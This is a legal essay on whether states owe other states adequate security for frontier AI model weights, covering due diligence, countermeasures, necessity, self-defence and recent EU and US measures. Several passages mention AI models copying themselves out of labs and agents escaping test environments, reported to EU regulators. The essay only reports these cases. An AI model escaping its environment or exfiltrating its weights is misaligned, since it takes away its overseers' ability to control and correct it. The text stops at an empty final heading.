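General knowledge of the risk is the easiest element to prove, while knowledge of a specific threat is the hardest. Every government with a leading AI lab knows that spies and criminals might want its models. Under the 2001 articles, a risk counts if a properly informed observer would have recognised it. The articles also require states to look for hazardous activities, so a government can't avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. But Britain had received warnings about a particular ship, and the court was convinced that Albania knew of particular mines. Neither case establishes that a general awareness of crime is enough.

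A complaining state can narrow this gap by telling the host state which lab is vulnerable, to whom, and why. Once the host state has a detailed warning, it is in much the same position as Britain after the American protests. The complaining state may be reluctant to give these details, because they could reveal how its intelligence service gathers information on foreign labs. A vague warning would reveal less, but it would also be weaker evidence that the host state knew of the danger. The International Law Commission wanted more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" before a host state had to reopen its assessment.

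The duty also depends on the host state's capacity to act. A rich country with a capable administration will find it hard to plead incapacity, while a poorer one gets more leeway but not a complete exemption. The location of the weights matters too. If an American company keeps a copy in a data centre abroad, both countries' governments may have authority over the copy's protection, and under the 2001 articles each must then comply with the duty.

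The test for seriousness combines the probability of harm with its size. It covers a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disastrous harm, but not a very low chance of merely significant harm. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be grave. The theft of a model that helps the thief attack hospitals for months could plausibly qualify. Theft probably would not qualify if anyone can already download an equally capable model. The test is hardest to apply to models that might help with biological weapons, because the possible harm is enormous and there is little evidence about its probability.

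If the danger is serious enough, a reasonable government would at least find out which labs hold dangerous models, require protection that matches each model's capabilities, inspect that protection, and make labs report thefts. The commission thought preventive measures should not be so expensive that they make the activity unviable, but that it may be reasonable to expect costlier measures if the threatened states help pay for them. A complaining state that wants a foreign lab to reach RAND's SL5, which no lab has reached, may therefore have to offer money or expertise.

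A state can meet its due diligence obligation and still fail to prevent a theft. If a government requires SL3 security and checks that a lab has it, but a leading intelligence agency steals the weights anyway, the theft alone would not put that government in breach. The case for a breach is strong if a criminal gang steals the weights of a highly dangerous model from a lab with only SL1 security, and the government had ignored repeated warnings. Many real disputes would fall in between, for example where SL4 was possible but slow and expensive to build.

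After a theft, the host state's duty becomes clearer and easier to meet. If it knows that a thief has a model capable of attacking foreign networks and doesn't warn other states, its position resembles Albania's in the Corfu Channel case, even if the lab's security was adequate. Albania might not have had time to notify all shipping, but it could have warned the approaching destroyers. A government could likewise tell other states which systems to repair first without publishing everything it knows about the theft.

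### The thief and the "physical consequences"

The 2001 articles apply only to activities that may cause harm through their "physical consequences". The commission added this limit to exclude harm from such things as monetary policy. A stolen model might well cause physical harm, for instance by helping someone shut down a power station, but that is not enough, because the harm has to arise from the physical nature of the activity itself.

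In the commission's own example, the articles don't cover the danger that a state's stockpiled weapons will be used in war, because stockpiling them doesn't cause that use. They may cover the danger that the stockpile explodes by accident, because explosives are dangerous by nature. Weights that a thief later uses for an attack look much more like the weapons used in war. Training a model and storing a file are also hard to describe as activities with a hazardous "physical quality". A complaining state could reply that computers and power lines are physical too, but by that reasoning the articles would cover nearly every digital activity.

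The articles might suit a model that copies itself out of the lab better than one that a spy steals, because such an escape comes from the model's own properties and is closer to an accident in the stockpile. A court would still have to accept software as the source of a physical hazard.

A complaining state would therefore do better to rely on the older cases, which do not depend on this limit. They also show that someone else's wrongdoing need not excuse the host state. Confederate captains sank the American ships, and unknown people laid the mines. In both cases, though, the state knew of a specific threat. The *Corfu Channel* principle also concerns a state that knowingly lets its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A lab's government is usually a victim of the theft, and the later attack may come from a third country. No court has yet extended the principle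 to such a case.

A state that wants to act before a harmful theft happens faces another difficulty. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If a host state's only duty is to prevent harmful thefts, it has not breached that duty until one happens, however poor its labs' security is.

Separate duties to assess and regulate a risk would avoid this problem. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing its environmental effects, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. By analogy, before any weights are stolen, another state's best complaint may be that the host state never examined the danger. The analogy is inexact because the duty to assess comes from environmental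 law.

### Does due diligence bind states in cyberspace?

Governments disagree on whether states have a binding duty to stop their territory being used for unlawful cyber acts. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for such acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands have since treated due diligence as a binding obligation. The British government argued in 2021 that, because states had described the norm as non-binding, there was not enough state practice to establish a specific duty in cyberspace. Israel and New Zealand had expressed similar doubts in 2020.

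Supporters answer that *Corfu Channel* stated a general rule, which applies to computers unless states agree on an exception. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations by experts invited by a NATO-accredited centre, takes this view. It requires a state to act against cyber operations from its territory that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. It accepts that a state may be responsible if it knew or should have known of the operation.

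Yet the manual gives little support to a state complaining about a foreign lab's weak weight security. Its experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures against operations that have not yet begun. It also deals with attacks launched from a state's territory or through infrastructure under its control, whereas a foreign spy's break-in at a lab is aimed at the host state's territory. The manual would fit better if the host state knowingly let the thief run the stolen model in one of its own data centres.

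The complaining state could try to avoid the dispute by presenting the lab as a hazardous business on land, like the smelter, rather than as a source of cyber operations. Britain's doubts about cyberspace would then matter less, but the state would again face the problem of "physical consequences". The 2015 UN group also recommended that states seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious digital tools and techniques, which is closer to the real worry. But a model made for general use may not be a malicious tool, and this norm is voluntary too.

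### Do states already have to regulate catastrophic AI risk?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate dangerous AI models. The paper is mainly about the risk that AI causes human extinction, but if its argument works, it would be strange for a state to have to regulate these models and yet be free to ignore their theft.

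They begin with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. It comes from environmental law, but they point out that treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also use it, and that it has a place in the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) rules on food safety. They connect it to due diligence through a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a state fails in its duty of diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

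Their next argument rests on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, expects states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if those threats are not immediate. In a case that Torres Strait islanders brought against Australia, the committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but states must protect people from what companies do. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI development, whether public or private, before anyone can prove how likely a catastrophe is.

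Both steps can be disputed. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and some scholars apply it only to the environment. Others think it allows states to regulate under uncertainty but doesn't require them to. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice also declined to let a precautionary approach shift the burden of proof. On the right to life, the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" to identified people before faulting police for failing to protect them. Druzin and colleagues reply that this test suits threats to individuals and that later decisions apply a less strict one to dangers facing whole populations.

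For stolen weights, the victims' location may be a bigger obstacle. Human rights treaties mainly require a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction, while a complaining state is worried about its own population. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, under which a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people abroad. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to apply similar reasoning in a climate case that young people in Portugal brought against 32 other governments. China has never ratified the covenant, and the United States has long held that it doesn't apply outside American territory. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state, but this leaves open how far the customary right protects people in other countries.

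Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis object that precaution would sacrifice the certain benefits of AI to prevent speculative harms. This is a stronger objection to banning a model than to securing its weights, because customers can still use a model whose weights are secure. But security costs money and can slow a lab down.

The argument shows how a court might extend existing law to AI, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. But the argument probably overstates what states have already accepted, so a complaining state that relied on it alone would have a weak legal claim.

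### Could California's law show what is reasonable?

Due diligence depends on what a reasonable government would do, so the laws that governments pass are useful evidence. Under the 2001 articles, states weighing the interests of the two sides consider the precautions that the complaining state requires for comparable activities at home, as well as regional and international practice. A state weakens its own case if it demands strict protection from a foreign lab but requires little of its own labs.

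California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is one of the few laws that mention model weights directly. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. A company that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

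This is good evidence that legislators knew about the danger and that a duty to plan for it is workable, but it does little to support any particular level of security. SB 53 sets no minimum comparable to SL3 or SL4, so a company could comply with a plan that stops criminals but not spies. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required reasonable protections against unauthorised access to the most powerful models, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

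One law doesn't create an international rule either. Customary law requires widespread practice that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to, and California did not pass SB 53 out of a belief that it owed other countries secure weights. If many governments adopted laws like SB 53 or the EU's security duties, a host state with no rules at all would look increasingly negligent.

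Meeting a national standard would not necessarily clear a state either. In the *Alabama* case, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal was uneasy with that definition because it could let a state use its own weak laws as an excuse. The United States could cite SB 53 to show that American labs are subject to some rules, but it would still have to show that those rules were adequate for the models they cover.

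## What pressure may another state lawfully apply?

A government can put considerable pressure on another state without proving that the other state has broken any law. It can complain in public, cancel a visit or stop an aid programme simply because it dislikes what the other state is doing. It needs a legal excuse only when the pressure would breach one of its own obligations, and harsher pressure is harder to excuse.

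Suppose a lab has trained a model that can break into the networks of hospitals and power companies with little human help, and experts don't expect an open-weight model to match it for a year. The lab has reached only SL2, so a criminal syndicate could probably steal the weights. The host state has no rules on weight security, and it has ignored two detailed warnings from the complaining state. These facts favor the complaining state more than the facts of most real cases would. At first, nobody has stolen the weights.

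### Requests and market rules

The complaining state may protest, ask how the lab protects its weights, and offer to pay for better protection. None of these steps is coercive, so none violates the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice defined that ban in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's suit against the United States for supporting the contras, a rebel force. The court held that intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

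The lawfulness of stronger pressure depends partly on whether the host state is free to decide how well its labs guard their weights. If due diligence already obliges it to protect other countries from the theft of a dangerous model, a demand that it do so doesn't take away a free choice. Otherwise, the state can argue that the same demand is an unlawful intervention if the threat behind it is serious enough.

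The complaining state can also set rules for its own market. It could forbid companies from selling access to a model with advanced hacking abilities unless they protect the weights to SL3. The lab could then improve its security or give up its customers there, and the host state wouldn't have to change any law. WTO rules on services generally bar a member from treating one member's companies worse than another's and, in sectors where it has promised equal treatment, from favouring its own. A rule for every lab, including domestic ones, is much easier to defend than a rule aimed at one foreign lab. But market rules put little pressure on a lab that keeps its model for internal use.

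### Withholding chips and money

An unfriendly act that breaks no obligation is called retorsion. The International Law Commission's draft commentary on state responsibility (2001) gives as examples limiting diplomatic contacts, imposing various embargoes and ending voluntary aid. The acting state's motive doesn't matter, and the target state need not have done anything unlawful.

The Nicaragua case shows how far economic pressure can lawfully go. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful individually but argued that together they violated the principle of non-intervention. The court rejected that argument but found that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The first question about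 an economic measure is therefore usually whether it would break a treaty commitment the complaining state has made to the host state.

The WTO's agreement on goods forbids most restrictions on exports to other members, including those imposed through licences. If both states are members, a state that refuses to let its companies sell chips to the lab can't assume that this is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. It would probably rely on an exception that allows a member to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". When China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to review national security decisions. But a WTO panel had held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that panels may check whether an emergency exists. Under that ruling,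 a state may find it easier to justify withholding chips from a hostile rival than from a friendly country whose lab is just as careless.

The commission calls the term "sanctions" imprecise, and calling a measure a sanction does not affect whether it is lawful. If the complaining state forbids its own citizens to do business with the lab, the ban may be retorsion, depending on the treaties between the two countries. If it freezes the host state's assets, it may breach several agreements and would need one of the excuses described below.

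### If the host state is in the European Union

The EU has a law against economic pressure, often called the Anti-Coercion Instrument. According to the European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries*, it applies when an outside country tries to push the EU or a member state into a particular choice by restricting trade or investment, or threatening to.

If the lab were in France and the complaining state threatened tariffs unless France passed a law on weight security, the EU could investigate. According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), such pressure is unlawful only if the outside country demands something that the target is not obliged to do and that falls within the target's sovereignty, and if the pressure is serious enough, given its aims and methods. The EU must also look closely at whether the outside country is pursuing a legitimate cause, such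 as international peace and security.

The complaining state could reasonably reply that due diligence already obliges France to act, and that keeping a dangerous model away from criminals is a legitimate cause. The second reply would be more convincing if the state required the same security of its own labs and had no commercial dispute with the French lab.

If the replies failed, the EU would seek a settlement and, as a last resort, could restrict trade or investment in return. The EU's Anti-Coercion Regulation binds EU institutions, not the complaining state, and it seems to reflect a stricter view of economic pressure than the International Court of Justice took in 1986. In practice, it mainly makes such pressure more expensive for the country that applies it.

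### Countermeasures need a breach

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes in response to another state's breach, to try to end that breach. The complaining state might, for example, stop honouring an air traffic agreement until the host state regulates the lab. Article 49 of the articles on state responsibility allows this only if the host state has already committed an unlawful act. If the complaining state is mistaken about that, even sincerely, it has broken the law itself.

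Before a theft, the complaining state would struggle to show a breach, because the host state has not yet violated any duty to prevent one. It would have to show that the weak security is itself a breach, or that the host state ignored a separate duty to assess the danger. No court has recognised such a duty for model weights.

A state may use countermeasures only to press another state to meet the obligation it has breached. If the host state's breach was failing to assess the lab, the complaining state could press for an assessment but not for SL4 or SL5 security, and it would have to end the countermeasures once the host state complied.

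The complaining state would also have to show that the breach injured it. A lab with unexamined security endangers many countries about equally, so it may be unclear which of them has the right to respond. The International Law Commission described countermeasures by uninjured states as controversial, called state practice "embryonic", and left the matter open.

The legal case for pressure by a single state probably first fails here for the hypothetical lab. Until a theft happens, the complaining state can refuse favours and limit trade where its treaties allow, but it has no secure legal ground for breaking its own obligations.

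### What the Security Council could do

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the UN Security Council may decide that a situation threatens the peace without waiting for a breach. Article 41 then allows it to order measures such as trade restrictions, and Article 42 allows it to authorise force. It could require every state to set a minimum level of weight security. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 similarly required all states to account for and secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

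Security Council action is the soundest legal route to strong pressure before a theft, but any of the five permanent members can veto measures against its own labs. These members include the United States and China, which have most of the leading labs, as well as France and Britain. The Council could act more easily against a smaller country, provided that no permanent member protected it.

### The wrecked tanker

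If the Council does nothing, the complaining state might plead necessity. This plea does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. It can excuse a breach of an obligation, but Article 25 sets several conditions:

- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community.
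- The state that pleads necessity must not have contributed to the situation.
- The obligation itself must not rule out the plea.

Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is the most appealing precedent. On 18 March 1967 the tanker ran aground on a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. Oil spread towards the English coast. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no other state protested. Two years later, governments adopted a convention on such interventions at sea.

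Britain bombed the tanker outside its territorial waters, without hitting another state's territory, after oil had begun escaping and it had tried the alternatives. The lab is inside the host state, its weights are still on its servers, and the complaining state can still offer money and engineers or withhold chips. It can also help its own hospitals repair their networks. These differences weaken a comparison that a supporter of strong action could make, that in both cases a private operator has endangered people in another country and its own government is not removing the danger.

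The court applied the conditions strictly in 1997, when it ruled on Hungary's withdrawal from a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary feared environmental damage and pleaded necessity. The court accepted that states can plead necessity but rejected Hungary's plea, partly because Hungary could have dealt with the dangers in other ways. A distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is established that it will happen. That would be hard to establish for the theft of weights. If thefts happened once every ten years on average, the chance of one during the model's one-year lead would be about 10 percent.

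The complaining state might want its own hackers to enter the lab's network and repair the weaknesses. This would be much milder than bombing a ship and might even help the lab, but the plea of necessity wouldn't cover it while other means remained, even if they cost more or took longer. The plea would be weaker still if the state's own spies had earlier left a back door in the same network.

Necessity is an even weaker excuse for military force. Article 26 rules out any excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, meaning one from which no state may depart, and the standard example is the ban on aggression. Any justification for an attack on the lab would have to come from the UN Charter.

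### The bombed reactor

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force against another state. Apart from force authorised by the Security Council, the main exception is self-defence under Article 51, "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but others reject this. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a boat supplying Canadian rebels, which British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that the need for self-defence be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

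Israel cited a danger at a much earlier stage when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. It argued that Iraq would use the reactor to build nuclear weapons and that the attack was self-defence. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter". All 15 members voted in favour, including the United States and Britain.

Osirak was in some ways a stronger case for force than our lab is. Israel accused a hostile government of deliberately seeking a weapon, whereas the host state here does not want the weights stolen. The lab's carelessness could lead to an attack only if a thief stole the model, decided to use it violently and chose the complaining state as a target. The Council would not accept a strike on a reactor that Israel expected to produce bombs, so it is hard to see why a strike on a badly guarded data centre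 should be lawful.

The resolution also noted that Israel, unlike Iraq, had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection. A state that attacked a foreign lab while its own labs were no better protected could expect a similar response.

There are two arguments for giving Osirak less weight. The first is that governments reacted more quietly when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, though they may have done so only because they were glad to see the reactor gone. The second is that thieves can copy weights in secret, so a state that waits until an attack is close may have waited too long. This is a serious argument about fast-moving threats, and the American and British governments have said that whether an attack is imminent depends partly on whether there will be another effective chance to stop it. But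 even on this looser view, somebody must be planning an attack, and in our case nobody has even stolen the model.

The ban also covers threats. If bombing the lab would be unlawful, so would an ultimatum to bomb it unless its security improves. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Any version of it that relies on threats of military strikes has the same legal problem.

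### After a theft

Suppose a ransomware gang copies the weights and, two months later, uses the model to shut down hospitals in the complaining state, and patients die.

The complaining state now has a much better case for countermeasures, because the harm has happened and the host state ignored two warnings about a lab that criminals could rob. If a court accepted that due diligence covers stolen weights, which is still uncertain, it could well find a breach. The host state can't undo the theft, but the complaining state could press it to secure the lab's next model and to make reparation. The commission allows countermeasures to obtain reparation even after the breach has ended.

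Article 52 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the procedure for taking countermeasures. The complaining state must first call on the host state to meet its obligations, then give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it urgently needs to preserve its rights, for example by freezing funds that the host state is about to move. The complaining state must suspend the countermeasures if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states.

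The response must also be in proportion to the injury, but it doesn't have to mirror the breach. When France refused to let an American airline change to a plane of a different size in London on flights from the American west coast, the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles altogether. An arbitration tribunal found this proportionate. In the Danube dispute, the court held that Hungary had broken its treaty, but that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was out of proportion to the breach.

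The complaining state could probably suspend a technology agreement until the host state inspects its labs, but it could not cut off medicines, because Article 50 protects fundamental human rights. It must also respect the safety of diplomats and, as far as possible, choose reversible measures. The reversibility requirement counts against hacking into the lab to destroy its models, which would also leave the gang's copy intact. If the lab has backups, the damage is reversible but achieves little; if it has none, the destruction looks like punishment, and countermeasures may not be punitive.

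Higher tariffs are legally risky. WTO members need the organisation's permission before they retaliate for a breach of its agreements, and careless weight security isn't such a breach, so the WTO couldn't authorise retaliation. The complaining state would have to rely on the security exception or argue that members may suspend trade obligations in response to other kinds of wrongdoing. Lawyers dispute whether they may. The EU seems to think this is sometimes allowed, since its anti-coercion regulation lets it respond to unlawful coercion by not performing its own international obligations.

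A state may aim countermeasures only at the state responsible for the breach. Companies elsewhere may lose business as a side effect, but the complaining state can't break its legal obligations to a third country just because the lab rents computers there. Allies that the breach didn't injure might not be entitled to take countermeasures, though they can still use retorsion. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by the countries that suffered from it, not by the United States.

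After the theft, necessity becomes a more plausible justification for acting against the gang's computers, but not the lab's. Suppose the gang runs the model on a server in a third country, a new attack on hospitals is hours away, and nobody in that country's government answers. The complaining state might have a real argument for breaking into the server and stopping the program. It would need good evidence that this was the only way to prevent the attack. If the gang had already spread copies to other machines, shutting down one server might not protect anyone.

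### "Unwilling or unable"

The deaths in the hospitals also make self-defence a serious question. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects are like those of a military attack, although they haven't agreed on the exact threshold. Even if this attack qualifies, the gang carried it out, not the host state. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that a state does not commit an armed attack merely by supplying weapons to rebels who fight another government. The host state here supplied nothing and only failed to stop a theft from one of its own companies.

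A complaining state that wanted to use force anyway would probably turn to the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state attacked by a non-state group may use force against the group in another country without that country's consent, if the government there is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. The United States used this language in a letter to the Security Council on 23 September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. A host state that can't get its labs to protect their weights might seem to fit the description.

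Support for the doctrine is substantial but far from universal. *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (Chachko and Deeks, 2016) lists ten states that had endorsed it explicitly, including the United States, Britain, Russia and Turkey. Three more had endorsed it implicitly, ten were ambiguous, and six objected, including Brazil and Mexico. The criteria favour the doctrine, because one clear invocation of the test was enough to place a state in the first group, which includes states that had criticised others for invoking it.

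A state's use of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine also doesn't prove that the state considers it law. Opinio Juris' *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* (2014) quotes Deeks's earlier admission that she had found no case in which states clearly said they followed the test out of legal obligation. She wrote this before the campaign in Syria, which produced many of the later statements. *Unwilling or unable test*, a scholarly article on that campaign, argues that the community of states as a whole still had not accepted the doctrine, and that accepting it would radically change the rules on the use of force.

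Even if the doctrine were settled law, the complaining state would have difficulty relying on it. The Dutch government's version, which Chachko and Deeks quote, has three conditions: the group has carried out an armed attack, it used the other state's territory to do so, and that state is unable or unwilling to stop it. The first condition fails before the theft because nobody has attacked yet. After the theft, the territory that matters is wherever the gang operates, which may be far from the lab. The doctrine might support action against the gang there, but it would not make the lab a lawful target.

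Bombing the lab would also not stop the gang, which has its own copy. Force in self-defence must be necessary, and in the Nicaragua case the court found that the American measures were not, partly because they began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. A strike on the lab two months after the theft would come too late in much the same way.

The lab could be a relevant target if the gang had taken control of its servers and were running the attack from inside the host state. All three Dutch conditions might then be met if the host state would not or could not intervene. But a government that can send police to a data centre and cut its power can usually stop such an attack. The complaining state would have to ask it to do so first, unless there was no time.

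## What demands have governments made so far?

Governments have rarely used these powers over poorly secured model weights. No state is publicly known to have threatened another because a lab left its weights easy to steal. The closest demands come from the European Union, which addresses them to companies rather than governments.

### Brussels writes to the labs

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55(1)(d), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 55*, requires these developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115*, a passage from the Act's introduction that the firm also reprints, extends this protection, where appropriate, to the model's whole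 life cycle and lists model theft and accidental leaks among the risks.

The word "adequate" in the EU's AI Act doesn't specify whether a lab has to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) partly clarifies this. The code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, each developer must state which attackers its measures are meant to stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, plus any other attackers the developer should expect given its models' capabilities. This resembles RAND's approach of grading security by the attacker, but the code doesn't prescribe a level. A lab at RAND's SL3 could probably meet the explicit minimum, but the European Commission could still argue that a very capable model will attract foreign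 spies.

The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download. European regulators have accepted that theft matters less when an equal or better open-weight model exists. Signatories must also report serious security breaches within five days, including cases where someone copies the weights or the model copies itself out. If companies comply, the EU may learn of thefts that labs detect but would otherwise keep secret.

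Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it. The Act still binds Meta, which must show another way that its protection is adequate.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), it can now fine a company with inadequate safeguards up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A large lab may worry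 more about these measures than about the fine, because it could lose its European customers.

The European Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent AI companies binding requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and security, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

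The security questions cover how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

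In October, Virkkunen also said that the risks were then mainly about cybersecurity, but warned that advanced models might one day help people develop biological weapons or fall into the hands of terrorists. That danger would make weight theft an international problem. The relevant benchmark for protecting weights from terrorists is SL3, but she didn't accuse any particular lab of falling short of it.

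The companies answered the August requests, and by early November the AI Office was studying their replies. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that she still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She had learned of some cases from the press.

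### Why a request to OpenAI is not a demand on Washington

The Commission's requests bind foreign companies because those companies sell in the EU. The rules behind the requests are, in legal terms, ordinary market rules, and they also apply to Mistral, a French company, and to Chinese developers. When the Commission asks OpenAI how it protects its models, it isn't claiming that the United States has failed in a duty to Europe.

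The Act, however, places few requirements on a model that a lab never offers in Europe, even if a thief could use that model to attack European hospitals.

Europe also depends on the companies it regulates. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, reports that the plan for AI and cybersecurity Europe presented in July 2026 consisted mostly of recommendations, and that Brussels was relying on negotiated access to American models. Two months earlier, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, the Commission still could not say whether it would get access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that journalists asked what would happen if such access became a security risk. The Commission's spokesman promised the necessary precautions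 but gave no details.

The American government may resist too. In July, after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". He wasn't talking about weight security, but a large fine on an American lab for guarding its weights badly could provoke the same reaction. The dispute would then be between governments, with the host state making threats to defend its company.

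Supporters of the Act worry more that the Commission will hesitate. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By November the Commission had gone no further than requesting information twice. Virkkunen called such requests the usual first step and said formal investigations were possible.

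### An American rule that never took effect

The United States came closer to making other countries' access to AI depend on security. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). The rule mainly covered chips, but it also placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

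The American rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Its scope was therefore similar to that of the European code, although the two had different purposes. Exporting covered weights generally required a licence, with exceptions based on where the weights would be kept and which company would hold them.

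The exceptions divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain and Japan, could keep covered weights in those countries fairly freely. They could also keep them in most other countries, but only if they met the rule's security conditions. A third group, which included China and Russia, was effectively closed to them. The rule also covered some weights trained outside the United States on controlled American chips.

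The rule got its leverage from limiting how many advanced chips countries in the middle group could import. A company that wanted to build a large data centre in one of these countries could get more chips if it met detailed security and reporting standards, so a government that wanted a large AI industry had a strong reason to make sure its data centres were secure.

The rule is the best example so far of a state using its control over something others need to improve the protection of weights outside its territory. But it mostly protected American technology that American companies wanted to send abroad, and its main purpose was to keep that technology from China. It was not a complaint about a foreign lab's security, and it did not ask any other government to admit that it had neglected its own labs.

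Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The concern about relations is relevant to any future attempt to apply such pressure, because many governments in the middle group had done nothing to provoke the United States and resented being treated as a security risk.

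The department promised a replacement, but no general rule on where American companies may keep closed weights seems to have followed. The remaining controls are mainly on chips. On the day of the withdrawal, the department issued guidance on how companies could keep chips from being diverted and warned them about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. A country that wants American chips may still have to accept security conditions in its licences or contracts, but those conditions aren't a common standard for weights.

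### Agents that got out

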